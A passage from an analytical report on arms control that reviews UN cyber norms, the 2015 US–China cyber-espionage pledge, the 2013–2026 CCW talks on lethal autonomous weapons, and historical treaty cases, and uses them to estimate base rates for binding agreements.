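- A state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber operations.

The norm on critical infrastructure is the closest of the eleven to arms control, but it covers only operations that already violate international law, so it adds little to a state's existing duties. It also covers damage and disruption but not preparation for them. A government can hide malicious code in a rival's power grid and arguably stay within the norm's wording as long as it never activates the code.

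### Breakdown and a permanent forum

The next expert group failed in June 2017. Western members wanted its report to confirm that the law of self-defence, the law of armed conflict and the right to take countermeasures all apply in cyberspace. Cuba's expert objected publicly that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations, and Russia and China reportedly had similar objections. In 2013, states had been able to agree that international law applied, partly because they left open what it required.

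In 2018 the General Assembly adopted two competing resolutions. Russia's created a working group open to every UN member, and the American one created another expert group. Both groups finished in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms, so the whole UN membership now supported rules written by 20 states. A second working group ran from 2021 to July 2025. According to UNODA, the General Assembly endorsed the group's final report in resolution 80/16. The report set up a permanent body called the Global Mechanism. This is the first permanent forum on the subject since talks began in 1998 (Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*).

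The Global Mechanism spent much of 2026 on procedure. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* reports that its first meeting, in March, ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would lead its two thematic groups. At the first full session in July, members adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, confirmed Australia and Egypt to lead the group on threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the group on helping states build their defences. States including Nicaragua and Venezuela argued over how to choose such leaders, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Members scheduled the groups' first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026.

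EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that states blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. One state's objection was enough, and it did not have to give a reason. The paper also finds a drawback in the Mechanism's permanence. The earlier working groups had a closing date, and states converged on a text as time ran out. The new body works in five-year cycles and holds a review conference only in the fifth year. Deadlines also helped the Ottawa and Oslo processes, so losing the closing date is a real disadvantage. EU Cyber Direct expects the first cycle to produce practical measures, such as a working directory of officials to call in a crisis, rather than new norms. The Mechanism can also take up artificial intelligence, which the second working group had no mandate to do.

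### Why norms and not a treaty

Limits on missiles work because each side can count the other's, which isn't possible with code. Its owner can copy it without leaving a trace and use the same program to test one network or break into another. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015), a briefing for the US Congress, quotes Chris Painter, then the US State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, as saying in October 2015, "I don't know what (a) cyberarm is." Inspectors would also need access to some of a government's most secret systems, and could expose software flaws that are worth little to an attacker once others know of them.

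These problems rule out a limit on possession, but governments could still agree to a treaty. They could ban attacks on hospitals without defining a cyber weapon, just as the Biological Weapons Convention bans agents according to their purpose. The 2015 norms already work this way, since they cover targets and conduct without mentioning particular tools.

Attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack, is a more serious obstacle to a ban on use. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, explains that investigators almost never find decisive proof. They combine clues such as the attackers' tools, targets, language settings and working hours, some of which an attacker can fake. Governments may have better evidence from their own spying but are reluctant to publish it. Investigators have nonetheless named the culprits behind many large attacks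 with some confidence, but it remains difficult to prove the case to the accused state's friends, or to a treaty body that decides by consensus.

Russia and Western governments also want to control different things. In 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct that would have committed states to curb information that undermined other countries' political and social stability. Western governments saw this as a licence for censorship. They want states to apply existing law to attacks on networks, and they fear that treaty talks would reopen the question of content and constrain only the countries that comply. Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements at the July 2026 session, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAMIB, a Russian information security association.

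This political dispute probably explains the lack of a treaty better than the technical problems do. Attribution has improved since 1998, but the two sides still disagree about as much as they did then. Under the consensus rule, either side can block the other's proposals, so they settled on voluntary norms, which both could accept.

### The US–China promise of 2015

The United States took a different approach with China. For years Chinese hackers had stolen designs and trade secrets from American companies. In early 2013 President Obama's national security adviser, Thomas Donilon, complained publicly about intrusions from China "on an unprecedented scale", and in June Obama raised the issue with President Xi Jinping at a summit. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking American companies, the first such charges against members of a foreign government.

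The threat of US sanctions seems to have been decisive. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on people and companies that profited from cyber theft, and by late summer newspapers were reporting that officials had prepared a list of Chinese targets. Sanctions would have spoiled Xi's first state visit to Washington. Segal and Laskai write in *A New Old Threat*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Beijing responded by sending Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. Rollins and colleagues noted that, as of mid-October, the United States had not sanctioned anyone under the order.

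The promise prohibited only theft meant to give companies a competitive advantage, and left both countries free to steal the same files for national security. Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* argues that the United States wanted to keep that freedom. Many targets, such as the maker of a navigation system, have both civilian and military customers, so an outsider often cannot tell which purpose a theft served. The promise is also a borderline case of arms control, because it restricted spying rather than attacks. It belongs in the record because it is a rare case in which the two leading AI powers agreed to limit how they use a new capability.

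China made a similar deal with Britain a month later, and the G20 countries accepted the same rule in November 2015 (Segal, *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*). American and Chinese officials also held two rounds of talks on cybercrime and opened a hotline.

### The fall in Chinese hacking

The best public data on compliance came from FireEye, which tracked 72 groups it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. It found 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them against networks in the United States. The number of active intrusions fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90 per cent drop in two years.

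Those monthly figures presumably count every intrusion active that month, so one that lasted a year appears twelve times. They cannot be counts of new break-ins, because 60 a month would have passed 262 within five months. The fall must therefore reflect victims finding and removing old intrusions as well as hackers starting fewer new ones. The data come from FireEye's own customers and investigations, and they include spying that the promise allowed.

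The larger difficulty is timing. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. Activity dropped further just before Xi's visit, perhaps to avoid embarrassment, but it was already falling. Analysts have offered several explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| American pressure | The fall began soon after the indictments of May 2014 | Xi was reforming the armed forces in the same period |
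| Military reform in China | Xi was centralising control over hacking units and punishing officers who used state resources for private gain | The main reorganisation came only at the end of 2015 |
| Better concealment | Work reportedly moved from the army to the more skilled Ministry of State Security | Nobody can count intrusions that nobody detects |
| A shift to other countries | The security company Kaspersky reported a nearly threefold rise in Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation firms in early 2016 | FireEye's data show an overall fall that includes 25 other countries |

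FireEye concluded that the September 2015 agreement was only one of many changes that had been under way for years. That is a fair reading of the dates, but it may understate the effect of American policy. The indictments and the threat of sanctions were part of the same campaign as the agreement, so a decline that began in 2014 could still have been a response to American pressure. The data do not separate the effect of that pressure from that of Xi's reforms, but they do show that the agreement itself cannot have caused most of the decline.

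Thirteen Chinese groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between the promise and June 2016, though FireEye often saw no data leave the networks. American officials also found malicious code in power grids and mobile phone networks, according to China Digital Times' *Chinese hacking activity despite continued threats* (2016). The promise covered such code only if its purpose was commercial theft.

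### The relapse

The restraint did not last. In November 2017 the US Justice Department charged three employees of a Chinese security firm with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble for commercial gain. In the spring of 2018 the US Trade Representative accused China of breaking the 2015 agreement, in a report that also helped justify tariffs on Chinese goods (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the deal, which China denied.

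The tariff dispute gave Washington a reason to accuse China, but several private security companies reported new intrusions too, so the relapse was probably real. Its size is less clear. Joyce also said attacks had fallen "dramatically" since the agreement (South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*), which suggests hacking in 2018 was still below its earlier peak.

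Segal and Laskai give two possible explanations for the relapse. China may never have meant to stop, and may have used the agreement to gain credit for a move to stealthier hackers that it had already planned. Or it may have stopped for diplomatic reasons and resumed when tariffs and investment restrictions left it with little to lose. The second explanation matters more for a forecast about AI, because it implies that a promise won by threatening sanctions weakens if the country that made the threat imposes penalties anyway.

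### Attacks on infrastructure since 2015

The UN norms have a worse record than the bilateral promise. A blackout in Ukraine, the first that hackers are known to have caused, took place in December 2015, the month in which the General Assembly endorsed the norms. Other attacks followed:

| Date | Target | Effect | Whom the accusers blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Ukrainian electricity companies | More than 200,000 customers lost power for several hours | Russia |
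| May 2017 | Computers worldwide (WannaCry) | Hospitals in England cancelled appointments and operations | North Korea |
| June 2017 | Ukrainian businesses and agencies (NotPetya) | The malware spread abroad and crippled shipping and drug companies | Russia |
| February 2022 | Viasat's satellite network | Modems failed in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe as Russia invaded | Russia |
| December 2023 | Iranian petrol stations | Most stations stopped working | Israel and the United States |

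The accused governments have denied these charges or declined to confirm them, and not every case clearly breaks the norm. For example, the Ukrainian armed forces used Viasat's network, and the laws of war allow attacks on military communications. NotPetya is much harder to excuse because it did billions of dollars of damage in countries that had no part in the conflict.

In February 2024 the United States and its allies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to American energy, water and transport networks, in some cases for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt those networks in a crisis. China denied this as well. *The New York Times* had reported in 2019 that the United States had placed similar code in Russia's power grid. If both reports are right, the major powers are preparing for attacks that the norm on critical infrastructure discourages, but have not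 yet breached its wording.

Defenders of the norms reply that the norms still shape how governments assign blame for attacks and respond to them. Seven governments, including those of the United States and Britain, jointly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018. When the European Union attributed the Viasat attack to Russia in 2022, it said that such conduct was contrary to expectations set by all UN members, including Russia. A shared standard makes it easier for countries to condemn an attack together, even if they disagree about the underlying law.

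This is evidence that accusers find the norms useful, but much weaker evidence that attackers hold back because of them. The United States indicted Chinese officers a year before the norms existed, so governments can punish hacking without them. States have generally avoided cyber attacks that would kill many people, but fear of retaliation explains that at least as well as the norms do.

### The cybercrime convention

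States have adopted one binding UN treaty about cyberspace, the convention against cybercrime. Russia sponsored the resolution that started the process in December 2019, and the General Assembly adopted the text five years later. The convention requires countries to criminalize acts such as breaking into computer systems and to share evidence with one another. The Council of Europe's older Budapest Convention, which Rollins and colleagues describe as a law-enforcement treaty, has a similar purpose.

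Both conventions are criminal law rather than arms control. They apply to people whom courts can prosecute and do not limit what a state's own army or intelligence services may do. A hacker acting on government orders may break another country's law, as the indicted Chinese officers allegedly did, but the government that gave the orders is unlikely to hand over its own officers. Counting the UN convention as a success would raise the base rate for binding agreements, even though the convention does not limit any state's own forces.

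### Durations and results

For the UN norms, time from mandate starts in December 2013, when the General Assembly set up the group that wrote them. Counting from the first expert group in 2004 would give about eleven years. For the bilateral promise, the first proposal counts as Donilon's speech of March 2013, in which he also asked China to help establish acceptable norms, and negotiations count as starting with Meng's visit in early September 2015. The leading powers accepted both texts politically, but neither is legally binding, so both fail the third test if "bound" means legally bound.

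| Measure | UN norms | US–China promise |
|---|---|---|
| Time from proposal | 16 years 10 months (September 1998 to July 2015) | 2 years 6 months (March 2013 to September 2015) |
| Time from mandate | 1 year 7 months (December 2013 to July 2015) | About 2 weeks (September 2015) |
| 1. Text adopted | Yes, July 2015 | Yes, 25 September 2015 |
| 2. Binding and in force | No; voluntary | No; a political promise |
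| 3. Leading military powers bound | Politically, not in law | Politically, not in law |
| 4. Compliance independently verified | No | No; private companies published partial data |
| 5. Behaviour has kept to it | No; states have attacked critical infrastructure | No; intrusions fell at first, but the United States reported violations by 2018 |

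## The talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. They have agreed on some general principles and on a description of the weapons, but not on binding limits. Russia and the United States both oppose a treaty on these weapons, although they disagree about cyber operations, where Russia has pressed for a binding treaty and the United States has preferred voluntary norms.

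### From informal meetings to a draft text

In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, asked governments to suspend work on weapons that could choose human targets by themselves. Pakistan then became the first state to call for a ban. That November the CCW's parties told their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the 2016 review conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the work, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group first met in 2017.

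In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles. These affirm that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons. They also affirm that people remain responsible for using these weapons because nobody can hold a machine accountable. Every government could accept the principles because they mostly restate existing law.

The experts had more trouble going further. Their last session of 2021 ended without any recommendations to that year's review conference, as Acheson (2021) reported in *From "constructive ambiguity" to unambiguous destruction*. The conference gave them ten more days of meetings in 2022. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, said the new mandate fell "shockingly short" of what the world needed.

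In 2023 the parties gave the group the more specific task of writing down the elements of a possible agreement. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, set these out in a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. The group spent 30 days on it in formal meetings over three years. Support for using the draft grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that it was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries had taken that position (Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026)). The CCW's formal process moved more slowly. Its annual meeting in November 2025 skipped the general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

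### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026, with nearly 130 countries taking part (Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)). In den Bosch presented it the following week to a meeting that was preparing the review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, records his summary of the agreed elements:

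- a description of lethal autonomous weapons;
- a statement that international humanitarian law applies to them;
- a requirement for control and human judgement, so that their use complies with the law;
- measures to reduce risks at each stage of a weapon's life;
- measures to keep people responsible and accountable.

At the same meeting, several governments described what the group had given up to reach consensus. Brazil said the text had lost references to reliability, predictability and traceability found in all earlier versions, and that its language on prohibitions was weaker. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. It did not name them, but *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that American and Russian representatives had pushed to delete or weaken widely supported provisions.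 *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) called the report "significantly watered down".

Governments also read the result differently. Most supporters of a treaty want a "two-tier" approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. France and Spain told the meeting that the report follows this approach, while Cuba regretted that it does not. Because the text allows both readings, it postpones the dispute over what to ban.

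### The deadline and the votes in New York

In July 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, a less demanding target. States have missed the deadline for a treaty, and whether they missed the one for launching negotiations depends on what counts as negotiating.

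The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all UN members, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly then votes again.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
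| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The number in favour has hardly changed since 2024, but the resolutions have become more demanding. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) asked the experts to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 text called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Keeping 163 votes for a stronger text is some progress, but the opposition has also become more powerful. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, and by 2026 the United States and Israel had joined them.

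### The review conference of November 2026

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons. They wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee handling the subject, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028.

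Before delegates could discuss either plan, they had to deal with a Russian objection about observers. The European Union attends CCW meetings as an observer and had often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war in Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and to avoid politics. In the week before the conference, this dispute kept two annual CCW meetings from adopting an agenda, according to Løvold (2026), *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. When the review conference opened on Monday 16 November, Russia blocked its agenda too.

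The talks on a mandate went ahead behind closed doors. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Delegates then revised the wording repeatedly, as Løvold describes:

| Stage | The group's proposed task |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
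| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

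Russia reportedly refused both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation is said to have told others that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By 2 a.m. the treaty's supporters had replaced "protocol" with "instrument", but Russia still had not agreed. The later loss of "negotiate" attracted the most attention, but giving up "protocol" was the larger concession, because a protocol to the CCW is legally binding and an instrument need not be.

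Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and any account of a closed meeting depends on what delegates choose to reveal. But *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post, also attributes the weaker outcome to Russian opposition. It names the United States and Israel as other opponents of binding rules. Russia seems to have made the last objections, while the United States had helped to weaken the expert report that the mandate was meant to build on.

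According to JURIST, the draft final document gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument. The group will then recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Either Russia or the United States can block a protocol at that stage.

### How many states want a treaty

Campaigners and journalists cite several totals for the treaty's supporters, but the totals measure different things. In New York, 163 states voted to start negotiations on an instrument, and the resolution's key phrase does not specify the instrument's legal force. Løvold cites 130 countries that have signalled support for a new treaty, from a list that includes countries both inside and outside the CCW. The 98 states counted during the conference include some that were only open to negotiating. More than 70 states were willing to negotiate on the experts' draft, and in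 August Stop Killer Robots (2026) put the number of CCW parties among them at 66.

A forecaster should use the figure that fits the forum. Under the CCW's consensus rule, none of these majorities is enough. If the parties adopted the two-thirds fallback that Rosert recommends and all 128 voted, 86 votes would be enough. A count of 98 suggests that supporters could reach that number, though states that are only open to talks might not vote for a binding text.

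### What the governments want

The Russian delegation told the September meeting that existing international law fully covers weapons that use AI, and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions. It also claimed that these weapons can reduce the harm of war. Russia accepts that people must control them but wants each state to decide how.

The United States prefers voluntary norms. In September its delegation praised the agreed description of autonomous weapons and the passages on human judgement, and asked for more work on how existing law applies. It proposed subgroups on legal and technical problems, more meeting days, and voluntary exchanges in which governments would explain how they comply with the law. Some of these are practical suggestions that a serious negotiation would also need, but they would keep the talks going for years without committing anyone to a treaty.

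Supporters of a treaty reply that general law leaves each government to interpret it alone. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches", and New Zealand argued that a binding instrument would set common standards and strengthen compliance. International humanitarian law already bans indiscriminate attacks, but it does not specify how long an autonomous weapon may search for targets or how much its operator must understand about it. A treaty could settle these points in advance instead of leaving them to each army, as the Russian position would.

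Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and limiting the rest. In August 2026 it joined the UN in a renewed appeal for binding rules (The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026)). After the conference, it said it regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

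China's statement in September was short and kept its position flexible. It supported the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. In a 2022 working paper, China had proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it limited to systems with features such as being impossible to stop once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support this ban while giving up very little.

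India said any rules should not impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technology. It wanted the experts to keep deliberating and to compare how governments apply the agreed elements, and it opposed parallel sets of rules. Israel voted against the October resolution and argued in earlier CCW sessions that existing law is adequate.

Other governments with advanced armed forces took positions in between. France said the next mandate could be to negotiate, but that it would accept any mandate that won consensus. Singapore argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states best able to build these weapons stayed outside it. Switzerland, which presided over the review conference, wanted binding law but was open to combining it with political commitments. Friday night's compromise wording took a similar approach, but Russia did not accept it.

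### Progress or failure

Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) reported that the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a significant step forward. Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, agreed and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty.

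Campaigners considered the decision a failure. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced technology, called it "an empty agreement". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said it pushed "the can down the road for two more years". A diplomat who had attended told Reuters that the military powers had put up many obstacles to a protocol but that one was still possible.

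The successive mandates give the Swiss view some support. In 2021 the parties asked the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). In 2026 they again asked the experts to "elaborate", but this time the instrument itself, so the experts now have to produce a complete text.

A mandate that leaves the legal form open can still lead to a binding result. In 2002 the CCW's parties told their experts to negotiate an "instrument" on explosive remnants of war without specifying its legal force, and a year later they adopted the binding Protocol V. The CCW's talks on cluster munitions had a negotiating mandate from 2007 but produced no agreement. These two cases suggest that the wording of a mandate matters less than whether the main military powers want the rule. The campaigners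 have the better case on that point, because neither Russia nor the United States gave any sign in November that it wanted a rule.

### Use in war

Armies have begun using autonomous weapons during the talks, though reports differ on how widely. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes a growing deployment of these weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. The Associated Press cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some cases but not widely. *The New York Times* reported in August 2026 on civilian deaths in Ukraine linked to autonomous weapons.

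Part of the difference is about definitions. Most military drones have a human pilot, but some steer themselves for the last part of a flight, after a person has picked the target, so that they still work when the enemy jams the radio link. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A drone that only follows a target chosen by its pilot would probably not meet this description, although a software update might change that.

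Battlefield use of autonomous weapons could help or hinder the talks. Civilian victims gave the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions much of their force, and reports of deaths in Ukraine may do the same for the campaign against autonomous weapons. The number of countries ready to negotiate on the experts' draft rose by about two-thirds in a year. But an army that depends on a weapon in a war is unlikely to give it up. Russia's delegation already speaks of the weapons' advantages, and the five countries that withdrew from the landmine treaty felt threatened by Russia.

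So far, battlefield use seems to have hardened both sides' positions. More governments want rules quickly, while the opponents in New York now include the United States and Israel. States banned blinding lasers before armies relied on them, but armies may soon rely on autonomous weapons, if they do not already.

### Other forums

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did in the Ottawa and Oslo processes. On 14 November, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process on that model. After the conference, Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people would now have to pursue rules elsewhere.

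The General Assembly is another possible forum because it can decide by vote. In 2024 it passed a resolution setting up talks in New York open to all states (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). The talks took place in May 2025, and the speakers included China and the United States (Reaching Critical Will, *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). The Assembly could also call a conference to negotiate a treaty, as it did for the 2017 nuclear ban. Panama has suggested calling a conference within the CCW by majority, under Article 8. That would overcome a refusal to start negotiations, but the conference would probably still work by consensus.

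Moving the talks out of the CCW would be harder than it was for cluster munitions. Russia said in September that talks elsewhere would be counterproductive. Even South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned against moving the subject. South Korea and India opposed splitting the work between forums. Brazil called the CCW the best path but said the goal could not wait indefinitely. The new mandate also gives hesitant governments a reason to stay until 2028, which they lacked when the Oslo process began.

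A separate treaty could also have much less effect on the weapons themselves, because Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly stay out, and China and India might too. Supporters would have to rely on stigma to influence these countries, as with cluster munitions.

### Durations and results

The time from proposal is counted from Pakistan's call for a ban in May 2013. States refused to call their November 2026 decision a decision to negotiate, but it was the first time they asked for the text of an agreement, so it serves here as the nearest equivalent to a mandate. On a stricter reading, states have not yet agreed a mandate. If they adopted a text in November 2028, the time from mandate, counted from the 2026 decision, would be two years, about the same as for blinding lasers. The time from proposal would be more than fifteen years.

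The 2019 guiding principles do not count as an adopted text, because states wrote them to guide further talks and they do not limit any weapon. The experts' elements of September 2026 do not count either, because they are material for a future instrument.

| Measure | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Time from proposal (since May 2013) | No text after 13 years 6 months |
| Time from mandate (since 21 November 2026) | No text after less than a month |
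| 1. Text adopted | No |
| 2. Binding and in force | No |
| 3. Leading military powers bound | No |
| 4. Compliance independently verified | No |
| 5. Behaviour has kept to it | Not applicable |

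## The cases counted together

Four of the five main cases have produced an agreed text, the exception being the talks on autonomous weapons. In the table, the UN norms represent cyber operations and the Oslo treaty represents cluster munitions.

| Case | Time from proposal | Time from mandate | Text adopted | In force | Powers bound | Verified | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 3 years 4 months | 2 years 5 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
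| Blinding lasers | 9 years | 1 year 10 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cluster munitions | 34 years | 1 year 3 months | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cyber operations | 16 years 10 months | 1 year 7 months | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Autonomous weapons | No text after 13 years 6 months | No text after less than a month | No | No | No | No | – |

Once governments had decided to negotiate, they finished these four texts in 15 to 29 months. The wait before that decision ranged from less than a year for biological weapons to 33 years for cluster munitions. A forecaster can therefore predict timing fairly precisely only once a mandate exists. Even talks with a mandate can fail, as did those on verifying the biological weapons ban and on a CCW protocol for cluster munitions.

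### From five cases to a rate

Three of the five attempts led to a binding agreement in force, two bound the leading military powers, and none provided for independent verification. The simplest estimates of a new attempt's chances of each outcome are therefore 60, 40 and 0 per cent. But five cases are too few to conclude that verification never happens. If the true rate were 30 per cent, all five would still lack verification about one time in six.

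A common correction, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is to add one imagined success and one imagined failure before dividing. With s successes in n cases, the estimate becomes

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For binding agreements, the formula gives 4/7, or 57 per cent. It assumes that every rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely before anyone looked at the cases. The same assumption gives a range that has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true rate.

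| Test | Count | Simple rate | Corrected rate | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text adopted | 4 of 5 | 80% | 71% | 36–96% |
| Binding and in force | 3 of 5 | 60% | 57% | 22–88% |
| Leading military powers bound | 2 of 5 | 40% | 43% | 12–78% |
| Independently verified | 0 of 5 | 0% | 14% | 0–46% |
| Behaviour has kept to it | 2 of 5 | 40% | 43% | 12–78% |

With only five cases, these ranges are too wide to rule out much. The 14 per cent for verification comes entirely from the imagined success. Statisticians sometimes add only half a success and half a failure, which would make it 8 per cent. The calculation also treats the cases as independent, but the same few governments took part in all of them and three of the five went through the CCW, so the real uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

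### A wider sample

More cases would narrow the ranges if they included failures. Scharre and Lamberth list 37 attempts at arms control since 1868 and rate only five as outright failures. But only one of the 37, the attempt to ban submarines, was a proposal that never took effect, so their list, like most treaty databases, is weak evidence on whether a proposal will become a limit.

The wider sample here contains 23 attempts, including the five main cases. An attempt qualifies if it meets all of these conditions:

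- A state or international body formally proposed the limit in or after 1899, and governments discussed it.
- The limit concerned a particular weapon, a kind of test, or a new place to put weapons.
- Some state had built the weapon, or other states thought it might, and the weapon in its modern form was no more than about fifty years old.

The age condition excludes landmines but admits chemical weapons because nerve agents dated only from the 1930s. The sample also leaves out export controls, treaties that only capped the size of arsenals, and the CCW's ban on fragments that X-rays cannot detect. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* calls that ban "arms control at its cleanest", but it is excluded because no army seems to have wanted such a weapon. Several attempts at the same kind of limit on the same weapon count as one case, and the scores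 refer to the first text that took legal effect or, if none did, the first that states adopted.

The selection and the scores are original to this comparison. They rest on one person's judgement, and no other researcher has checked them.

### The added cases

**Before 1945.** In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague adopted declarations against dropping projectiles from balloons, firing gas shells and using expanding bullets. The balloon ban lasted five years, and Germany and France did not join when other states renewed it in 1907. A month into the First World War, a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians. The German attack at Ypres kept to the wording of the ban on gas shells, but Scharre and Lamberth point out that Germany had already fired 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian troops in January 1915. Those shells failed only because the gas liquefied in the cold. Armies have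 generally kept only the ban on expanding bullets, though police forces still use them.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 required submarines to warn merchant ships before attacking and to provide for their crews' safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning was easy to ram or shell, and submarines had no room for survivors. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

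States never adopted the rules on air warfare that experts drafted in 1923, but in 1938 the League of Nations unanimously condemned the bombing of civilians. Britain and Germany at first tried to spare each other's cities. That restraint collapsed after German bombers lost their way on 24 August 1940 and hit central London by mistake.

**Nuclear weapons and missiles.** In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. It built on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. According to AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, that report proposed that a UN authority own and operate all mining, refining and production of nuclear material. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and states have never agreed on a replacement that binds the countries with nuclear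 weapons.

India called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. States signed a comprehensive ban in 1996, which NTI's *U.S.-Russia Arms Control in Peril* (2019) still listed as not in force.

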